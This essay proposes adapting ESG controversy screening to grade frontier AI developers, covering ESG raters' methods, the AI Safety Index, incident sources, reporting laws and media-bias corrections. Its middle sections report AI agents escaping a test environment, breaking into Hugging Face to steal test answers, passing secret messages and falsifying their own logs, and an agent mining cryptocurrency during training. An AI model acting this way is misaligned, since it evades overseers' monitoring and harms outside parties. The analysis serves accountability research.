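# Controversy screening in ESG ratings as a model for grading the conduct of AI developers

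## What controversy screening is and how AI developers are graded today

An ESG rating is a score or letter grade for how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Specialised firms produce these ratings and sell them mainly to investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, who use them to choose or exclude shares and to decide which issues to press with the companies they invest in. The largest providers cover much of the listed economy. MSCI, for example, rates roughly 9,000 issuers of shares and bonds.

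Much of the material behind a rating comes from the rated company's own sustainability report, policies, targets, and answers to the provider's questionnaire. The policy score is the part of the rating based on this material. Investors learn more from it about what a company has promised and disclosed than about how the company has behaved. For example, a mining company can have an exemplary dam safety policy even if one of its dams recently burst. S&P Global (2026), itself a ratings provider, listed a "tendency to emphasize disclosure over demonstrated outcomes" among the standing problems of ESG scores.

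Most providers therefore also keep a separate record of controversies. A controversy is a reported incident or practice in which a company allegedly caused or contributed to harm or misconduct. Examples include an oil spill or a series of discrimination lawsuits. Controversy screening means finding and grading these reports, then using the result to check, discount or override the policy score. A provider's grade for a company's whole record is the company's controversy score.

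MSCI (2026) illustrates how separate the two records can be with a hypothetical lawsuit alleging that a company pays women less than men. MSCI may conclude its controversy case if a court dismisses the allegation or the company publicly addresses it, but a company-wide diversity policy or a statistic showing that the pay gap is narrowing has no effect on the case. Likewise, a company with no human rights policy gets no controversy case if there is no allegation against it.

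Providers differ on whose losses make an incident a controversy. The French rater EthiFinance, in its *ESGRA Controversy Analysis Methodology* (2025), looks for events likely to hurt the rated company's reputation, legal position or finances, and its sustainability performance. MSCI starts from harm to people or the environment, though it presents the product as a guide to reputational risk. Under Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Research* (2025), analysts separately judge each event's financial risk to the company and its impact on everyone else, and the worse result stands. A public grade for AI developers would need to judge impact on others, because an incident can injure many people and cost the developer very little.

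### Six providers and a common procedure

MSCI gives every controversy case a score from 0 (worst) to 9 and a colour-coded flag. It also files each case under one of 28 themes, such as biodiversity and data privacy. A company's overall controversy score is the score of its worst case, and a company with no cases scores 10. Investors can read this score separately from the main ESG rating.

Morningstar Sustainalytics sells its controversy research as a separate report, with categories from 1 to 5 (worst). A subset of the events can also lower the management score in its main product, the ESG Risk Rating.

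S&P Global factors controversies into its main ESG score. Its analysts monitor the news throughout the year for its Media and Stakeholder Analysis (MSA), which the *MSA Methodology Guidebook* describes as an integral part of the annual Corporate Sustainability Assessment, the basis of the score. S&P Global also uses the same controversy data in a separate product that screens more than 16,500 companies against the principles of the UN Global Compact, a set of norms on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

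The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) acquired its ESG scores when it bought the data firm Refinitiv. It publishes a score based on company-reported data, a controversy score, and a score that combines the two. ISS, best known for advising shareholders on how to vote, sells a corporate rating and a service called Norm-Based Research, which flags companies linked to alleged breaches of international standards.

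RepRisk differs from the other raters because its business is recording incidents, and it has no policy score to correct. RepRisk's *A suite of reputational risks and business conduct solutions* describes an index from 0 to 100 and a letter rating from AAA to D, both of which measure what the firm calls business conduct risk. The firm's customers include insurers as well as investors.

The scales vary a good deal, but the work behind them follows much the same order:

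1. The provider collects reports from news media, regulators, courts and campaign groups, and gathers those on one matter into a single case. Some providers also correct for attention bias, the distortion that arises because some companies' incidents are more likely to reach the press than others'.
2. It checks the reports. This means deciding whether a source is reliable, and what role the company had: whether it was responsible itself or only connected through a supplier, partner or customer. MSCI vets its sources and states that it does not fact-check the allegations.
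3. It grades severity, usually from the kind of harm and the number of people or places affected.
4. It ages the case. A case has a status, such as ongoing or concluded, and a decay rule sets when it counts for less and when it drops out of the record.
5. It combines the cases into a controversy score, and in many products joins that score to the policy score. The provider may take a discount in proportion to severity, or apply an override, by which one grave case caps the overall grade or excludes the company altogether.

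### The AI Safety Index of Summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the nearest thing to an ESG rating for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July and listed no later edition at the start of December 2026. The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and the French company Mistral. The Institute chose them based on their standing on a public leaderboard of models and their continued investment, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

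The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public, including technical documents, company policies, benchmark results and press reports. A 35-question survey filled some of the gaps, and five of the nine companies answered it.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Testing for dangerous capabilities, outside testers | C+ |
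| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling future systems | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, policy engagement | B+ |

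Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades into a domain score and the six domain scores into an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are based on absolute standards, whereas S&P Global's ESG score ranks a company against its industry peers.

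Most of the 37 indicators concern what companies have written, tested or disclosed, and the Institute acknowledges that it must assume official company reports are truthful. But in this edition it also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from those companies' commercial conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". ESG providers began looking for controversies because of the same problem, and the Institute responded to it in Summer 2026 by adding a record of incidents.

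### The incident indicator

The new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", is one of two added to the Current Harms domain, which had seven indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and now has nine. The other covers military use of AI. Under the new indicator's definition, the Institute's staff document publicly reported safety incidents that involve a company's AI products and "where serious potential or actual harm occurred", and the company's response to each. Its stated purpose is to provide "a reality check" on the safety measures companies describe publicly. Reviewers are to ask whether harm occurred, whether the company disclosed it openly, and whether it took corrective action.

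The record for each company consists of one or more paragraphs, each with a heading, that describe what happened, or what plaintiffs, prosecutors or journalists allege, and link to the reports. A further passage usually gives the company's reaction, often in a spokesperson's words. The entries vary widely and include lawsuits over suicides, a database that DeepSeek left publicly accessible, and a theft of source code from Mistral. Alibaba Cloud's entry concerns an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during a training run until a firewall flagged the traffic. This is closer to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

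The grading sheet's only scale is for the domain as a whole, so reviewers have no set way to weigh a near miss at one company against a death at another. An A requires no meaningful safety failures, a C allows "occasional moderate failures", and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. A reviewer has to give a single grade that covers four sets of benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, military contracts and the incidents. Neither the Institute's account of its method nor the Current Harms sheet contains a severity scale for single incidents, a decay rule, or a correction for attention bias.

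The Institute applied the same search protocols to every company, but this does not correct for uneven press coverage. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind name the most cases, and readers cannot tell from the sheet alone whether these companies' products did more harm or whether the companies have more users and more journalists watching them. The sheet also lists a lawsuit from 2024 beside events from spring 2026 without indicating whether the older case should count for less. The neighbouring sheet on military use has a note that some claims rest on contested or unverified reporting. The incident sheet has no such note about the strength of its evidence, though it often uses the word "alleged".

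It is also hard to work out how much the incidents affect the overall grade. Current Harms makes up a sixth of that grade. If reviewers weighed its nine indicators equally, the incident record would account for one fifty-fourth of the total, a little under two per cent. A reviewer could instead let the incidents decide the whole domain grade. Even then, the procedure has nothing that works like an override, and a fall from A to F in Current Harms by every reviewer who graded it would lower the overall score by only about two thirds of a grade point. The incidents' weight is therefore between zero and a sixth, and outsiders cannot narrow that range because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

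Google DeepMind and xAI have identical averages on three of the four benchmark indicators: 0.87 on HELM Safety, 0.77 on HELM AIR and 0.57 on TrustLLM. But Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and xAI an F. In their comments on xAI, the reviewers cited the sexualised images, some of them of minors, that its Grok model produced in large numbers. This incident record probably lowered xAI's grade, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the two companies also differ on other indicators in the domain. For example, the Institute credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking.

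Leaving all this to judgement has some merit. MSCI needs a fixed scoring table because its analysts must treat thousands of companies alike. Seven experts who read about nine companies can manage without one. They can also respond to kinds of incident that a fixed table would not cover, which is a real advantage in a field where the incidents change character every few months.

The drawback is that nobody can separate the factors behind a grade. xAI scored 1.17, a D, in the winter edition and 0.65, an F, in the summer edition. Some of that drop may reflect new incidents, and some may reflect the addition of the first indicator that counts incidents. S&P Global similarly complains that ESG scores swing when methods change, and that it is hard to see how policies and controversies turn into a final number.

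Discretion also makes it easier to accuse the Institute of bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users add their own safety controls. Written rules would let Mistral identify the step it rejects, though they would not settle the dispute.

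Such rules already exist for scoring policies. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks that companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries and grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for its Safety Frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel sets the scores. SaferAI's ratings are almost purely a policy score. They measure what a framework commits a company to, so two developers with the same framework would get the same rating even if one kept every commitment and the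 other broke them all.

A developer's documents are therefore graded against 65 weighted criteria, while its incidents are assessed through a few paragraphs of prose and a reviewer's discretion. AI developers have no conduct score, meaning a grade that applies stated rules to what others have observed a company do. Such a score would be the counterpart of an ESG controversy score, for which ESG providers have written rules covering each step from the first news report to the final grade. The question is which of these rules could supply what the incident indicator lacks, and which would fail when applied to the safety conduct of an AI developer.

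## Collecting reports of incidents

ESG providers find controversies by reading what others publish about companies. RepRisk's software screens more than 150,000 public sources in 23 languages and takes in over 2.5 million documents every day. It removes duplicates across languages and clusters what remains, reducing the total to about 150,000.

That would still be a thousand documents a day for each of the firm's 150 or so analysts, so software also selects most of what they look at. It picks out company names, predicts which documents describe a relevant new incident, discards the others and sorts the queue by priority. Two analysts then correct the software's tags and rate each incident for severity, the reach of the source, and novelty (whether the company has faced the same issue in the same place before). They write a short summary with help from a text-generating model, and a senior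 analyst checks the entry before publication.

FactSet's *At a Glance*, a guide to the RepRisk data feed, lists RepRisk's sources as media, stakeholders and other third parties. It presents this "outside-in" view as a way to tell whether a company's policies lead to real performance. By that description, a company's own sustainability report is not a source. Excluding it suits investors who buy the data to check what companies write about themselves.

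Sustainalytics casts a wider net. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Research FAQ For Companies* sorts acceptable sources into six types:

- leading global and national media
- company reports and regulatory filings, along with regulators, courts and intergovernmental bodies
- large NGOs, leading universities and research institutes
- local and regional news outlets
- trade press, labour unions and industry coalitions
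- small NGOs and think tanks

Sustainalytics analysts take up a case only if it fits one of 58 incident types, which range from emissions and waste to data privacy and business ethics. They then attach the incident to an "event", a file on one theme at one company, so a later report on the same matter updates the file instead of counting as a new case. A research team looks daily for new incidents and for news on old ones. The company can comment, but Sustainalytics accepts only public documents as supporting evidence.

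### What a search for allegations misses

ISS gathers its material in a similar way, from tens of thousands of news, social media and stakeholder publications. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research* plainly states the method's limit: "In the absence of allegations, there is no trigger for research." Someone outside the company must first notice a harm, connect it to the company and publish the allegation. People who live downstream of a mine can usually do this, but the method works badly for harms that victims cannot trace. It also overlooks almost all near misses, since they have no victims to report them.

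Many of the most important incidents at a frontier AI developer happen inside the company, during tests or internal use of unreleased models. The summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, became public largely because it had an outside victim. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

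A daily search for OpenAI's name would probably have missed the first of those announcements. If the agents had escaped without entering anyone else's systems, only OpenAI could have reported the escape. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. Outsiders learned in late August, from OpenAI's technical report, that before the breach the company had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Reuters later connected OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

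All of this came to light after the evidence cut-off for the Future of Life Institute's summer index, so it could not affect OpenAI's grade. Daily monitoring would have picked up the breach in July, but not the irregular activity in May.

The breach is also a good test of how a rater links reports. Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's admission, a legislative hearing, OpenAI's technical report, an outside inquiry and a subpoena all concern one matter, but a team that counted documents would record six incidents. If the team instead opened one case in July and added to it, the record would improve each month, first with the developer's name and later with evidence of what the developer had known.

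Sustainalytics' published list of event types has no obvious place for such a case. "Data Privacy and Security" would cover the intrusion, but no heading covers a system that acts outside its developer's control, so an AI rater would have to add one.

### Where reports about AI developers come from

The table lists the main channels. Its last two rows refer to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, state laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents.

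| Channel and who reports | What triggers a report | What the public sees | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: submitters, then human editors | A published account of harm or near-harm involving AI | Every entry | Often long, as editors check by hand |
| OECD monitor: software that reads the news | Press coverage | Every entry | Short, once the press has the story |
| Court filings: plaintiffs and prosecutors | An injury or suspected breach of law | Most complaints | Months or years after the harm |
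| System cards: the developer | The release of a model | The document, sometimes redacted | Until the release |
| Threat reports: the developer | The developer's decision | What the developer includes | The developer decides |
| Whistleblowers: staff | A personal decision | Only what they tell the press | Unpredictable |
| Evaluators with inside access | An agreement with the developer | What the agreement allows | About six weeks in the Hugging Face case |
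| SB 53: developers or the public | A "critical safety incident" | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 | 15 days to reach the state |
| RAISE Act: developers or the public | A "critical safety incident" | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 | 72 hours to reach the state, from 2027 |

### Databases, courts and regulators

The AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. These counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also tracks the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's software found a record 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate, it would log about eleven times as many incidents in a year as the Database did in 2025.

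The gap comes mostly from differences in method. The Database's editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement, which produces better records but fewer of them, and the entries lean towards English-language media and high-profile cases. The OECD's software scans news in many languages and has broader coverage. The Database's editors also keep adding cases from past years, so a low count for a recent quarter may only mean that they have not caught up.

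Nobody seems to have published a count of the entries that concern frontier developers, and the totals are a poor guide to it. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 in detail. In one, xAI's Grok chatbot produced antisemitic messages after an update that relaxed its filters. The other two were frauds, one a romance scam that used deepfakes of a Chinese actor and the other a wave of fake shopping sites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. The accounts of these frauds do not name the maker of the AI tools. A rating team would therefore have to read the entries and tag them by developer. This is feasible because the two sources together produce about a dozen entries a day, and an analyst could dismiss many of them from the headline.

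Court complaints are more detailed than database entries. The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, which the Future of Life Institute lists in its index, contain allegations about particular users and conversations. But a rater sees such complaints only after someone has suffered harm and found a lawyer. They also concern products that people can use, since nobody outside a company can sue over a failed internal test they don't know about.

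Regulators can demand documents that plaintiffs cannot see. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the summer's incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). A rater can add the subpoena to a case because it is a public, dated event. But the documents OpenAI hands over may stay confidential for years, and members of Congress who asked the company for key records have had little success.

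### Developers' own disclosures

Excluding company material, as RepRisk does, would be a mistake when grading AI developers, because their documents are often the only source on internal incidents. Without OpenAI's technical report, outsiders would know far less about the warning signs the company missed, and newspapers could not have reconstructed them from public evidence.

The most regular of these documents is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, limits and tests. New York's law, which borrows its language from California's, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a frontier model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card with the same content meets this requirement, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI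 Models* (2026). But the duty to publish starts with a release, so an incident involving a model that the company releases a year later, or never releases, may be reported late or not at all.

Threat reports have a different gap. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes accounts of malicious users it has caught and blocked. These are useful evidence of how criminals use its models, but a rater should not expect them to include the company's own lapses.

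A sensible rule is that a developer's admission can open a case or make it more serious, but its claim to have fixed the problem cannot close a case without outside support. Sustainalytics' second source type already includes company reports, so there is precedent for admitting them.

The rule creates an incentive to keep quiet about incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary disclosure, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. A conduct score could easily add to that pressure. Those collecting reports cannot remove the pressure, but they can record who disclosed each incident first, so that graders can treat prompt disclosure by the company differently from a leak.

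### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees see incidents that their employers do not announce. SB 53 gives some of them a protected way to report to the state, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. According to the National Law Review, the attorney general will release annual reports based on them from 2027, but these will be anonymised, so raters cannot count them against a particular company. That leaves raters with what staff tell journalists or post under their own names. A public resignation over safety, such as an Anthropic researcher's in 2026, is a lead to follow up rather than an incident.

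Outside evaluators who work within a company are a newer source of reports. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has staff at Anthropic, and OpenAI has let in four outside assessors. These evaluators can read logs and question engineers, while ESG analysts do not get this kind of access at mining companies.

How much a rater learns depends on the terms of access, and the Hugging Face inquiry shows how restrictive these can be. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach. In late August the two groups reported what no outside reporter could have found out: agents inside OpenAI's systems had left one another secret messages on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

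But the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. A conduct score would need those assessments. The inquiry therefore provides strong evidence about the models' behaviour but only weak evidence about OpenAI's. A rater would be wrong to treat the lack of findings about management as evidence that the company had managed well.

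### Reports that the law requires

In late 2026, mandatory incident reports give a rater almost nothing to use, even though California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Such reports ought to be the best source, since they do not depend on a journalist's interest or a company's goodwill.

The threshold is the main problem. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the four categories:

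- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

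A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Only the deception category covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. Arnold and Llerena thought it might apply to the Hugging Face breach, but doubted that anyone could show the required increase in catastrophic risk. They also objected that a company must know whether deception occurred, and what it implies, before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help people find that out.

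An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside the law.

The reporting duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

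Even a report that met the threshold would stay hidden from the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs the portal through which developers and members of the public file confidentially. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor and other government bodies, but Cal OES's yearly report, which starts in January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same exemption, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, and the state's first anonymised report will follow a year later. In both states, the reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, so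 it leaves out when the company first had reason to worry.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds another channel. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it commits them to reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive valuable information this way, and note that the Act allows the EU to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. This helps governments, but a private rating team should assume it will not see any of the information.

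The laws may soon become more useful. A state report on 18 November recommended that California expand incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the report, cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The legislature has not passed the proposed expansion. New York's new oversight office can already require further information after an incident, and it could use that power to get publishable accounts.

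Until then, a rater can use the yearly totals only to check how complete its own list is. If California counted twelve critical safety incidents in a year and a rater had found two that fit the definition, the rater would know that its list was missing most of them, but not which companies were involved.

The exemption in California's reporting section covers the state's copy of a report, and nothing in the section stops a developer from publishing its own. A rating team can therefore ask the developer for the report, and a refusal is worth recording.

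### A minimum source protocol

A team of two or three people that follows about nine developers does not need RepRisk's machinery. It needs a fixed routine that covers channels where nobody has made an allegation. The following would be enough to start with:

1. **Fix the search list.** For each developer, write down its models, products, subsidiaries and senior staff, in English and in the language of its home market. With the Future of Life Institute's nine companies, that means Chinese and French as well as English.
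2. **Fix the incident types.** Five would do at this scale: harm to users or bystanders, criminal misuse of a model, a security breach at the developer, a model acting beyond its authorisation, and a broken public commitment. Include near misses in every type.
3. **Search daily.** Run the list against news services, and read new entries in the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Also search for attacks or failures that victims attribute to an unnamed AI system, and keep these in a holding file until somebody identifies the developer.
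4. **Check primary sources weekly.** Read court dockets, regulators' announcements, developers' incident pages and threat reports, and publications by evaluators. Read every new system card in full, whether or not anyone has complained about the model.
5. **Ask every developer the same questions each quarter.** How many incidents has it reported to California, New York or the European AI Office? Will it release the reports? Has any model reached an outside system without permission? Publish the answers, and list the companies that do not reply.
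6. **Open one case per matter.** Give it a number and attach every later report to it. Record when the incident happened, when the developer first knew, when the public first knew, and who disclosed it.
7. **Label each source.** Note its type and any limits on what it could examine, such as the dates and topics that an embedded evaluator agreed to leave out. How many sources a case needs before it counts is a separate decision.
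8. **Log empty searches.** Record the date and the channels checked even when nothing turns up, so that a blank entry for a developer means that the team looked and found nothing.

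## Correcting for uneven media attention

Even when a rater runs the same searches for every developer, the newspapers, databases and court dockets it searches cover some developers more than others. The English-language press, for example, writes far more about OpenAI than about Z.ai. This attention bias affects whether an incident is recorded and, under several providers' rules, how much it counts toward the controversy score. A rater can correct the second problem by giving heavily covered incidents less weight, but that doesn't recover incidents that nobody found.

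### Which incidents get into the record

The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents covered in the media, which prefer surprising or controversial incidents. According to the paper, totals in such collections usually reflect how people report incidents more than what happened.

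The number of articles attached to an entry is no better a measure of attention. One submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. If a rater divided by the article count to correct for publicity, they would largely be correcting for how long a volunteer kept searching.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It lists the overrepresentation of large, English-speaking companies among the limits of its data. OpenAI is outside the sample because it does not file with the SEC, but it has more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Readers cannot tell why from the count alone, as with the Future of Life Institute's incident sheet.

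ESG controversy data have the same weakness. The asset manager Mirova's *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors* summarises a study by Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud, who found that companies based in English-speaking countries were five times more likely than average to appear in a controversy, and those based in French-speaking countries three times more likely. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of media that rating agencies read, and consider the data reliable, to some extent, only for large companies based in France, Britain or the United States.

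Mirova's summary gives no sample size, and the multiples should not be applied directly to AI developers, which are all far more prominent than the average listed company. But a bias in the same direction could affect any index like the Future of Life Institute's, where three of the nine companies are Chinese. Searching in more languages would help. RepRisk now lists 30 languages, including Chinese, and Mirova expects better translation software to change the pattern of coverage in the coming years.

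Company size also matters, though most published work concerns the policy score, where size is an advantage. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* found that larger companies, and those with more resources for supplying ESG data, scored significantly better in the ASSET4 ratings, the forerunner of Refinitiv's. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated the test on the newer database, measuring size by employees, assets, market value and revenue, and found that the bias remained, although Refinitiv said it had minimised it. Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets* reports that the bias had grown since 2019.

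Large companies tend to get better policy scores because they can afford staff to write policies and reports, and worse controversy scores because more journalists follow them. The same probably holds for AI developers. The two errors may partly cancel when a rating provider combines the scores, but they are not necessarily the same size.

### How coverage adds weight

RepRisk grades every source by its "reach", its readership and its importance in a given country. Local media, small NGOs and social media have limited reach. Most national newspapers, international NGOs and government bodies above the local level have medium reach. The few outlets with a global audience have high reach, and FactSet gives the New York Times and the BBC as examples. Reach is one input to the RepRisk Index, along with severity, novelty, frequency and timing.

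RepRisk records an incident once, from the most influential source that carries it, so fifty copies of a wire story count as one incident. The same matter can enter the data again if there is a new development, if a more influential outlet reports it, or if the issue reappears in the same country after six weeks. A new development often contains news about the company's behaviour, but a report in a more influential outlet may only repeat the story. RepRisk treats a reappearance after six weeks as a possible sign that the problem is unresolved, which is reasonable, though it could equally reflect journalists' interest in the company.

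These rules make sense for an index of reputational risk, because a scandal on the BBC threatens a company's reputation more than the same scandal in a local paper, but they would distort a conduct score. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face breach contained the best outside evidence about what OpenAI's agents had done. Yet these two small research groups would probably rank low on reach, while a global newspaper's short summary of their findings would rank at the top.

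Sustainalytics used to build publicity into its scores even more directly. Under Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Methodology* (2024), analysts gave each incident two marks from 1 to 10, one for its impact on people and the environment and one for reputational risk. Part of the second mark was "notoriety", which rose with the number of news items, the reach of the outlets and the tone of the articles. The other part, "exposure", also depended on how often the news reported on the incident, so heavy coverage could raise the same mark twice.

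Morningstar Sustainalytics has since changed its method. Its *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025) separates impact from financial risk and bases impact on four factors: scale, scope, remediation and the company's role. None of these depends on publicity. Reputation is still one component of the financial risk assessment, so media coverage can still raise an event's category. An AI conduct score needs only the impact assessment, so it can leave out publicity.

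RepRisk also has two rules that work in the other direction. Its index reacts less to a new incident when a company already has a long record, and its flag for likely violators of the UN Global Compact has a higher threshold for companies under heavy scrutiny. The first rule would be a mistake for AI developers. If a lab's models escape from their test environment five times, the fifth escape should count for more than the first, because the lab has had four chances to learn. The second rule is closer to what is needed, but RepRisk's overview does not give the size of the adjustment, so outsiders cannot check whether it is fair.

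### LSEG's correction for company size

LSEG's older score multiplies the number of controversies at a company by a published weight that depends on market value (LSEG, 2026): 0.33 for companies worth 10 billion or more, 0.67 for those worth at least 2 billion, and 1 for the rest. LSEG calls these "severity weights", although they have nothing to do with how bad an incident was. Three cases at a large company count about as much as one at a small company. If a company grows from 9.9 to 10 billion, the weight on its whole record halves.

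LSEG then ranks each company against others in its industry. In its worked example of 22 water utilities, 20 have no controversies and score 100. The other two have one controversy each, but the medium-sized company scores 75 and the small one 25. Without the size weights, both would score 50, so the 50-point gap comes entirely from their difference in market value.

The newer model, described in LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026), replaces the three classes with a curve. It first scores a company from 0 to 5 in each of ten categories of controversy and averages the results into a raw score, S. LSEG then looked at how raw scores vary with market value, m, averaged over two years. When it plotted the logarithm of S + 1 against the logarithm of m, the points fitted a straight line with a slope of about 0.21. LSEG treats that line as the bias and divides it out:

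adjusted score = min(5, 1081.05 × (S + 1) ÷ m^0.2117)

The exponent determines how much the formula corrects for company size. If one company is worth ten times as much as another, the formula divides its S + 1 by 10^0.2117, or about 1.63. If it is worth a hundred times as much, the divisor is about 2.65. The exponent is also the clearest available estimate of how strongly controversy scores rise with size, since it comes from LSEG's own data.

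The other constant is unsuitable for reuse. LSEG says a company with no controversies scores 0, but the formula gives a positive number even when S is 0. If m is in dollars, every company worth less than about $106 billion gets the maximum score of 5, even with no controversies. LSEG mentions a further scaling to the range from 0 to 5, which presumably fixes this, but does not give the details. LSEG (2026) kept the same formula and constants in its July update.

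A regression on market value captures everything that grows with company size, not only press attention. Large companies run more factories, employ more people and sell more products, so they probably cause more harm in total. LSEG's correction removes that part of the difference along with the media bias. The resulting score measures whether a company has more controversies than is normal for its size. That is useful to an investor choosing among companies, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how much damage a company has done.

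The correction also does not adjust for language or country. LSEG takes its controversy data mainly from Reuters, so an incident that only the Chinese press covered will be missing from that data, whatever the company's market value.

LSEG scores each category of misconduct on a separate scale, based on the number of cases at an average company, because the press covers some kinds of misconduct much more often than others. A single new case of child labour gives a category score of about 4.5 out of 5, while a single new antitrust case gives about 1.2. An AI rater could likewise use a separate scale for internal failures, which reach the public far less often than complaints about chatbots. LSEG estimated its scales from a core set of 1,000 companies, but nine developers are too few for that, so the rater would have to set the scales by judgement and publish its reasons.

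### Market value and AI developers

Market value is a poor yardstick for frontier developers. *Whose Risks Count?* leaves OpenAI and Anthropic out of its sample because they are private companies, which have no daily share price. LSEG offers only underlying data, without scores, for the 1,300 private companies it covers. Providers can still record controversies at companies that have no market value. Morningstar Sustainalytics announced in May 2026 (*News Releases*) that it would extend its controversy research to the largest unicorns, private companies that investors value at over a billion dollars. But a rater can't apply LSEG's formula to private companies unless it uses valuations from funding rounds.

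Those valuations would make a developer appear to behave better if investors became more optimistic. If a developer's valuation rose fivefold while its products, users and safety record stayed the same, LSEG's formula would divide its adjusted score by about 1.4 once the two-year average had caught up.

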